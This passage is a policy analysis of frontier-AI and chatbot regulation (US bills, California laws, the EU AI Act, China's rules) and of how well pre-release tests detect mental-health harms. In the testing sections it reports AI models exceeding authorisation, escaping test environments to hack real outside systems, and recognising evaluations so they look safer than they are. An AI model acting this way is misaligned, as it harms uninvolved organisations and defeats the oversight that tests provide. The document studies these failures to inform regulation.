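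| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outside auditor check this every year |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access, with a report at least every six months |

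An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. A verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records and examine the company's systems, using methods that the Commerce Department approved when it licensed the verifier.

The verifier accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this standard would allow a model worth $500 billion to society to carry a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion. Most people would probably want a much lower risk, especially if they were likely to suffer the disaster while someone else earned the money. There is also no reliable way to estimate a new model's expected benefits or catastrophic risk.

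In the virus case, a verifier would probably conclude that the filters were inadequate and recommend improvements. It would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have two weeks to explain what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. A company that gave false answers or withheld access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the improvements or to delay the launch while it considers them. The verifier might not have examined the model before the launch, because its reports follow a calendar rather than the company's release dates.

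Only the secretary of commerce could stop a release because of a bad assessment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

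This power would be much stronger than either state's, partly because it also covers unreleased models. But the bill makes it the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If a commerce secretary were too close to the industry to act, nobody else in the executive branch could restrict a model on that ground.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are broader than the power to act that it grants. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, notes that several reportable incidents, such as losing control of a model, needn't harm anyone. The company in California that had no duty to report a harmless breakout would have to report it under this bill.

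Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) recorded the federal bill as under deliberation after its introduction on July 23. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. If passed, it would override state rules on the same subjects, including much of SB 53 and RAISE. The Illinois legislature has also passed an audit requirement, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the proposals.

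### Testing by the government

Federal testing before release is currently voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a framework for some frontier developers to share models with the government before launch, so officials can check them for national security and cybersecurity risks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require government testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would run the program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would try to break the models' safeguards and look for dangers including loss of control, use as weapons, scheming,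 and serious threats to civil liberties or competition. A developer that released a model without complying, even as a free download, would pay at least $1 million a day.

A developer complies by taking part in the program and providing what the department asks for. It doesn't have to get a good result, so the program falls short of pre-market approval. In the virus case, the department would give the developer a formal report on the danger, and the developer could still launch. But officials would know about the problem, and a developer that ignored a written government warning would be in a very weak position if someone later sued it.

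The bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. That system might include licenses, but Congress would have to vote again to create a licensing system. The secretary would also have to develop options for government control, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

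### Could AI have something like the FDA?

Some writers want the approval step that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves out. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. In *Safe before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued that developers of advanced models should have to prove safety at several checkpoints and that regulators should keep checking afterward.

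When seeking approval for a drug, the manufacturer defines its use by naming a disease, a dose and a group of patients. A general-purpose chatbot has no such defined use, and the same model may write a wedding speech for one person and answer a suicidal teenager. Drugs also have uses beyond those approved, because doctors can lawfully prescribe them for other conditions. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that this accounted for 21% of the uses of the common drugs they studied. But a doctor usually decides whether an unapproved use makes sense, and a chatbot's user has no one in that role. The comparison with drugs works better for an app sold to treat depression, which has a defined use and which the FDA may already be able to regulate as a medical device.

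Drug trials also measure agreed outcomes, such as survival or blood pressure. Researchers can run similar trials of companion chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did for attachment and emotional health, and a regulator could require one before a new companion app goes on sale. A trial that could detect a change in suicides would have to be impractically large. No acceptable trial exists for catastrophes. Testers cannot ask volunteers to try to make a dangerous virus, for example, so they use substitutes such as difficult questions about laboratory work. It is disputed how well these substitutes predict real danger.

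A third difference is that a drug stays the same after approval, while a chatbot company may change its product every week. The FDA must approve major changes to how a drug is manufactured in advance, which is tolerable because they are fairly rare. If each chatbot update needed new approval, the company might leave a dangerous fault in place while it waited for permission to fix it. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for a described set of changes, along with the tests that each change must pass. This might work for a chatbot update that only improves crisis responses, but it would be much harder to use when the company replaces the whole model.

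Delay is the final problem. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of the application, and the trials before that usually take several years. Developers often replace their best models within months, so a model could be out of date before a regulator finished reviewing it.

Drug regulation has shown that rules that are too lax and rules that are too strict can both do serious harm. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that this more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have helped people.

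Delaying a frontier model usually does less harm than delaying a drug for an untreatable disease, because users can keep using the previous model. The delay could still do a lot of harm if the new model was much better at medical research, for example. Mistakes are also easier to correct when a company runs a model on its own computers, because it can switch the model off. It can't do that once people have downloaded the weights, so the case for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

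A workable version of the FDA idea would therefore probably be narrow. A regulator could approve companion apps for children, where the use is clear and researchers can measure some of the harms. It could separately decide whether a frontier model gives too much help with weapons. It would be much less realistic to ask one agency to certify a general-purpose chatbot as safe for every use.

### The European Union

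The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most powerful models, but not to wait for approval before releasing them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, though developers can try to rebut that presumption. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

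The act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious, large-scale effects on public health. A chatbot that made millions of people emotionally dependent might pose such a risk, though SB 53 would not cover it.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it. They also agree not to release the model unless its risks are acceptable under criteria they have set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. In the virus case, a signatory would have to hold the model back until it judged the risk acceptable, but it wouldn't need the Commission to agree before release.

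The Commission can overrule that judgment afterward. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

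Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2 exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, except for tests "in real world conditions." The companies could argue that they had intended to run simulations, and the Commission could respond that their agents broke into real systems.

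These incidents also show a weakness in regulating AI models like drugs. Unlike an experimental drug, an AI model can hack another company before it is released. A regulator that examined models only when a developer wanted to sell them would have been too late to prevent these hacks, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power at least covers development and internal use.

### China

China comes closest to requiring approval. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Formally, the requirement is only to file, but in practice a company that builds its own model waits for the Cyberspace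 Administration of China to accept the filing before launching. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 generative AI services.

The company tests the chatbot itself or hires someone to do it, and regulators can then question the chatbot too. A 2024 technical standard set numerical targets, and a national standard with similar tests replaced it in 2025. Under the 2024 standard, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

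The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. Other risks include discrimination and harm to people's physical or mental health. The First Amendment would bar an American legislature from copying the first category. The last target is sensible for any country, since a chatbot could be made safe by refusing everything, but it would then be useless.

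A fixed pass rate can also miss a serious danger. The filters in the virus case stop 98% of requests, so they would comfortably pass. A 2% failure rate may be acceptable for insults, but it is far too high for help with a weapon, because the user can ask again. China's rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so the rules do little about dangers during development.

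### Cost, delay, large firms and competition with China

Critics of testing laws object to their cost, which depends heavily on how the law is designed. SB 53 mostly requires documents that leading developers already publish, as Anthropic pointed out when it supported the bill. The California Legislature expected the state's Office of Emergency Services to spend perhaps a few million dollars a year. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court shouldn't impose the maximum for a missing form. Still, a short correction period for harmless errors would do little damage.

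Licensed verifiers would cost more, but the FRONTIER Act requires them only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Even if verification cost such a company $50 million a year, that would be at most about 1.5% of its average annual spending on AI development.

Delay is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a weak one to the laws in California and New York, which let a company publish its report on launch day. Supporters of approval can reply that a legal duty delays every covered company, so a careful developer no longer loses customers to a rival that skips the tests. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, warning that without it developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. Under a shared rule, the public would still get useful models later, but companies would lose one of their main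 reasons to rush.

Another concern is that large firms will benefit from regulation because they can afford lawyers and auditors, while startups can't. Legislators have responded with revenue and spending thresholds. Business groups opposing SB 53 then objected that these thresholds leave out small developers with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Both complaints have some merit, but a law can't exempt every small company and also cover every dangerous model. One compromise would be to exempt small developers from the paperwork but not from a ban on releasing models with specified dangerous capabilities.

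Large firms could also gain influence over the people who check them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Only a few companies would be large enough to need one, so a verifier that lost a single client might lose much of its income. The bill tries to prevent this influence by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry and threatening their licenses if models they approved prove inadequately protected. Congress would also get a yearly report on their independence. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they are guilty of willful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not make them liable to victims. Having the government assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers would address the conflict more directly.

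DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built very capable models even though they need the regulator's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public. Compulsory testing before release is therefore compatible with a fast-moving AI industry. This partly answers the most common objection to strict testing, that it would help China overtake the United States.

But Chinese developers can keep training more powerful models and using them internally while they wait, and the tests focus heavily on what a chatbot says. An American rule that stopped development for months could set developers back much more. The objection is strongest against a rule like that, or one requiring approval for every update. It is very weak against a requirement to test for a short list of catastrophic dangers while development continues, because a few weeks' delay in selling a model to the public wouldn't stop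 the developer from improving it or the US government from using it.

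## Whether tests before release can find the dangers

A legal duty to test chatbots is only as useful as the tests. A test that a court or regulator relies on should measure the harm the law is meant to prevent, predict how the chatbot will treat real users, give similar results when repeated, and be hard to game. Current tests for harm to users are fairly good at finding frequent, obvious failures but much worse at showing that a chatbot is safe.

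### How testers look for harm to users

The simplest method is to send the chatbot single messages and grade each reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and others assembled more than 2,000 user messages for this purpose, covering six kinds of mental health crisis. Such tests cost little to run and make chatbots easy to compare, but they can't show whether safeguards weaken after several hours of conversation. They also miss replies that are harmless once but harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating them while the user gets worse.

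Testing long conversations takes more work. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Most of the researchers work at Spring Health, a mental health company. The test has three steps:

1. A second AI model plays the user, following one of 100 invented profiles that clinicians checked. Thirty profiles have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. Each simulated user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
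2. A third model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. It rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do.
3. The researchers calculate how often the chatbot followed best practice on each of these five points, and how often its behavior had a high potential for harm.

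A legal test would also need a pass mark, which VERA-MH doesn't have. It produces 20 percentages for each chatbot, and a legislature or regulator would have to decide which of them matter and how high they should be.

Human experts can do the grading instead. *CounselBench* collected 2,000 evaluations from 100 professionals, who judged chatbots' answers to mental health questions. But assembling such a panel for every update would be slow and expensive, so most large tests use a model as the grader.

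Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested whether a model grades VERA-MH conversations the way clinicians do. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, although all the clinicians worked for Spring Health and the study used an earlier version of the test with only ten profiles.

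### Do test conversations resemble real ones?

The same clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Few distressed teenagers write this way. The researchers have since changed the simulated users' instructions, but they note that there is no agreed standard for realism. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

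VERA-MH also tests the model's text through an API, so it does not cover pop-up warnings, alerts to parents or other app features. Each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. The test is in English, and its profiles mostly reflect life in the United States.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an evaluation in August 2026 in which it tried to make simulated users more realistic by using anonymized patterns from real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned the chats and sent Transluce the patterns. Transluce then ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. Automated graders checked the conversations for 14 kinds of behavior that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

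The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used. The simulated users included many deliberately difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

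According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most models still helped too readily with requests such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes a single reply urged the user to seek support and also supplied the harmful material. A test that only checked for a hotline number would pass that reply.

Even the best of these tests grade replies against experts' ideas of a good reply, rather than measuring whether the user ends up better or worse off. Expert judgment is a reasonable substitute, since it would be unethical to test a chatbot by exposing suicidal people to bad answers, but it is unknown whether chatbots with higher scores cause fewer deaths.

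### Repeating a test until the chatbot passes

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so its test score varies from one run to the next. Suppose a law requires acceptable replies to 95% of 200 test messages, and a chatbot's true rate is 93%. It should fail, but it has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If the company can run the test five times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 60%.

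Belli and colleagues warn about this kind of cherry-picking. They also acknowledge that a company could train its chatbot to do well with their 100 published profiles. Each run generates new conversations, so the chatbot can't memorize the answers, but it could still learn to handle those profiles better than it handles real people.

An independent laboratory could prevent most of this by running the test itself, deciding in advance how many runs to count, and using profiles that the company hasn't seen. However, outsiders can't check the quality of secret profiles. A regulator could keep the current profiles secret but publish the method and a sample of profiles, as exam boards publish old papers.

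### What outside testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it hadn't yet had a chance to test the product. It published its results on October 7 in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

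The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, before the launch, and again afterward, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. The institute expected ChatGPT to provide one at least 95% of the time.

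| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Provided any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed the 95% threshold for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. It did better at avoiding direct harm, generally refusing to give self-harm methods or restrictive diet plans and consistently refusing sexual roleplay. The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of what it wrote in response to crises was sound.

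The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on each of more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. OpenAI had promised to alert parents in high-risk situations, but no alert arrived. The institute received four alerts over weeks of other testing. In another test, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

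OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that most of the alert tests might have finished before the parental controls were active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Linking two accounts takes about three hours to have full effect. The institute replied that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than that, and stood by its interpretation. OpenAI also said that its system can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). The institute's age test lasted seven days, so it may have stopped too early, though a 13-year-old would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

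OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. That doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the number could rise if more teenagers discussed a crisis, or if ChatGPT showed hotlines to teenagers who didn't need them. The institute found that ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't call for any. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had also said that the new model applied safety boundaries for minors more consistently, but a chatbot can improve at refusing dangerous requests and still fail to refer a teenager to a professional.

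The institute's evidence that the launch made things worse is mixed. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is about 20 replies and less likely to be chance, but OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. The institute didn't calculate how well its graders agreed with each other. It also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, which would give it a reason to be lenient, though it says it has full editorial independence.

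A test required by law would almost certainly have caught the missing referrals. A chatbot that meets a 95% standard would almost never score as low as 74% by chance, and ChatGPT was failing by a similar margin before the launch. But if the law had required a test without setting a pass mark, OpenAI could still have launched.

Testers would have found the problem with alerts only if they had tested the whole product with linked accounts, not just the model's text. They would also have had to wait until every feature was ready. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but didn't launch them until September 10. A test of age prediction would need accounts that had been active for weeks. A legislature that wants these safeguards to work would have to require tests of each one and define what counts as working. For example, OpenAI says it deliberately let teenagers leave study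 mode when a parent had scheduled it, but the institute counts this as a failure.

### What 3,000 successful conversations can prove

Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent test conversations with simulated suicidal users, and the chatbot handles all of them safely. The company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that failed at that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of handling all 3,000 safely.

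OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,200 failures a week, or more than 60,000 a year. Most might not lead to an injury, but some could.

A company could lower this limit by testing more. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one company's chatbot costs around $220, or roughly a dollar a conversation. At that price, the larger test might cost about $3 million, which OpenAI could easily pay but many startups could not.

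The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use. If the company generated all 3,000 from the same 100 profiles, most of them might be near-repeats. In the extreme case, where the chatbot always succeeds or always fails with a given kind of user, the company has tested only 100 kinds. Even with a perfect score, the chatbot could then still fail with up to 3% of all kinds of user.

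### Updates, unexpected uses and models that notice tests

A test result applies only to the version the company tested. ChatGPT's October 2025 update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but another update could make a chatbot worse just as quickly. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, filters and features rather than a separate model, and OpenAI can change any of them without changing the model.

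People also use general-purpose chatbots in ways that testers didn't plan for. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier mental health tests focused on emergencies. The company's new test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships. But no list of situations will be complete, and the right answer can depend on facts the chatbot doesn't have. Someone who asks for help with a story about suicide could be a novelist or could be describing their own plans.

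Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it. If a model behaves more carefully when it notices a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

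Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. US regulators exposed this in 2015. An AI company can get misleading results without cheating, because a model may learn during training to recognize tests. It is unclear how much this affects tests of mental health conversations, but a model might well recognize a test if a simulated teenager's messages are too polite and businesslike. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

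### When testing causes the harm

Tests of mental health conversations can use simulated users to avoid putting anyone at risk. Tests of hacking ability are more dangerous because the model has to try to break into something. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behavior reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

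A model can therefore also be dangerous if it takes less care because it assumes it is in a test and nothing is real.

After its own models intruded into Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorized to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but the test did not exist until after the intrusion, and a perfect score has the same limits here as in the sampling example.

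A law that requires companies to test models for hacking ability will lead to more of these tests. It should therefore require companies to check that the test system is cut off from the internet before they start, to have someone who can stop the test, and to notify anyone whose systems a model enters. Otherwise, people who never agreed to take part would bear some of the risk.

### What imperfect tests catch, and what monitoring adds

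Supporters of required testing can accept these limits and still argue that tests catch gross failures. GPT-4o was one of the older models that reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of Transluce's conversations. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in ten conversations is less than 1 in 100,000. A small, cheap test would have exposed the problem if someone had thought to test for delusions. The company would also have had a record of the result, which could help an injured person prove in court that the company knew of the danger.

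Rare failures are easier to find after release, when there are many more conversations to check. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 1,000 crisis conversations. A company that checks 100,000 of them at random should find about 100 failures, compared with about three in a test of 3,000. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of the good conversations, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, but clinicians could review all 1,100 or so flagged conversations. Monitoring also covers real teenagers, long chat histories and the latest update to the model, and it lets the company check whether the model behaves differently in real use than in tests.

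Companies can use what they find after release to improve the next test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes an evaluation of the models on cases that users flagged. A regulator could require companies to report failure rates and serious incidents, as car manufacturers must report safety defects.

Monitoring requires examining some of people's most private conversations, and the company controls the evidence. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic is one way to protect users, but under it Transluce had to trust the companies' scans. An outside evaluator could check the scans by examining a small sample under strict confidentiality. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November will also evaluate its monitoring systems.

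Monitoring can't protect the first person affected by a chatbot's failure. A company could limit that danger by testing the chatbot first, then releasing it to a small group of adults who know it is new, and offering it to more people only if the failure rate stays low. If the product is aimed at teenagers, the company would eventually have to include some teenagers in the small group, and it should have working parental alerts before it does.

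## Bills on chatbots and the people who use them

California will soon require companies to assess a companion chatbot's dangers to children before releasing it. Most bills on chatbot harms deal instead with who may use a chatbot and how it must interact with users. Several states have enacted such laws since 2025, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

California's chatbot rules are changing quickly. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) has imposed basic duties on companion chatbot operators since January 2026. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed a much longer law, SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and most of its rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

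### Barring minors

The strictest duty is to keep children off a chatbot altogether. The clearest example is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), S. 3062, which Senator Hawley introduced with Senator Blumenthal and others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version 22–0 on April 30, 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Under the bill, nobody under 18 could use a companion chatbot, even with a parent's permission.

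The bill defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive answers that its maker hasn't fully written in advance. A chatbot counts as an "AI companion" if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also does at least one of the following:

- it persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment, or engages in interactions where the user discloses emotions;
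- it presents a persistent persona and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The bill would also create two federal crimes that apply to all chatbots, not just companion chatbots. The first is offering a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them such material. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or to commit imminent violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term.

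The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the bill's other rules. State attorneys general could only ask a court to order compliance, and families would get no new right to sue.

It is unclear how often a chatbot must induce self-harm before its maker commits a crime. Suppose a company tests 3,000 conversations and finds that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in three. The company knows this sometimes happens, so it could face more legal risk than a competitor that never tested. The words "reckless disregard" reduce this problem, since a prosecutor could argue that the competitor was reckless not to test.

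California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexual interactions, among other things. According to Newsday, the state could have sought $25,000 per violation, and the industry objected that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he worried that such broad restrictions could unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. His concern was reasonable, because no number of successful tests can prove that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed a multimillion-dollar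 lobbying campaign. The industry may well have lobbied hard, but the bill also had the flaw Newsom described.

A ban also stops harmless and even helpful uses. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that targeted safeguards and better parental controls would protect children without cutting them off from useful tools. Supporters of the GUARD Act can reply that it leaves general assistants available, and that nobody has shown companion chatbots to be safe for vulnerable teenagers. The available studies don't settle this disagreement.

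A ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Congress could argue that a companion chatbot differs from a game because it simulates a relationship with a particular child. But the government would probably have to show that the relationship causes harm, and there is still little evidence that it does.

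### Which chatbots count?

The GUARD Act's definitions work fairly well for a homework helper. An app that answers only algebra questions isn't a chatbot under the bill, which excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. An app that helps with every school subject probably is a chatbot, but not a companion if it sticks to schoolwork. If the company adds a cartoon owl that greets the same child every afternoon and asks how she is feeling, the app has a persistent character that may simulate a relationship. The company might then have to bar children from using the app, even though it was built for them.

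A video game shopkeeper that discusses only swords and quests probably falls under the same exclusion. If it also talks about the player's parents' divorce, and remembers it the next day, it looks like a companion. SB 243 is clearer about games, because it exempts a game character that discusses only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.

The hardest case is a general assistant that a teenager treats as a friend. Such an assistant usually says it is an AI and doesn't play a fictional character. But a 15-year-old might tell it that her boyfriend has left her, and it might respond warmly. Whether that response simulates "emotional interaction" depends on how a court interprets the phrase. Many children discuss their feelings with AI, so such exchanges aren't rare.

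A company that feared the broad reading could check every user's age, or train its assistant to change the subject when a teenager became upset. Changing the subject might be worse than the problem, since a teenager in distress could feel rejected. The EFF says the revised definition is narrower than the original but still unclear in borderline cases.

SB 243 avoids part of the difficulty by covering chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT, whether or not a particular teenager treats it as a friend. A broad definition is easier to accept in SB 243 than in the GUARD Act because SB 243 adds safeguards without banning any users.

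### Checking age

A company with a duty to check age must do more than accept the age a child gives. Under the GUARD Act, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and unfreeze each one only after verifying that the user was an adult. It would also have to verify the age of new users and recheck all users periodically. Hawley's original version required age checks for all chatbots, but the committee limited them to companion chatbots.

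The company could use government identification, or age information that a bank, app store or device maker derived from verified identification. The bill would also allow other commercially reasonable methods, but typing in a birth date wouldn't be enough by itself.

The EFF objects that the methods named in the bill are tied to people's real identities. Millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank, and others may give up a chatbot rather than identify themselves. Someone who wants to ask about an abusive husband, for example, may reasonably want to stay anonymous.

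The bill addresses part of this by limiting what data companies may collect and how long they may keep it, and by forbidding them to share or sell it. These rules help only if the data stays secure. In 2025, hackers broke into a contractor's systems and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 Discord users' ID documents, some of which users had submitted to prove their age.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on pornographic websites gives supporters some help in answering the free-speech objection. But the Texas law in that case restricted sexual material that the government was already allowed to keep from children. Most conversations with companion chatbots aren't sexual, so a court could apply a stricter test.

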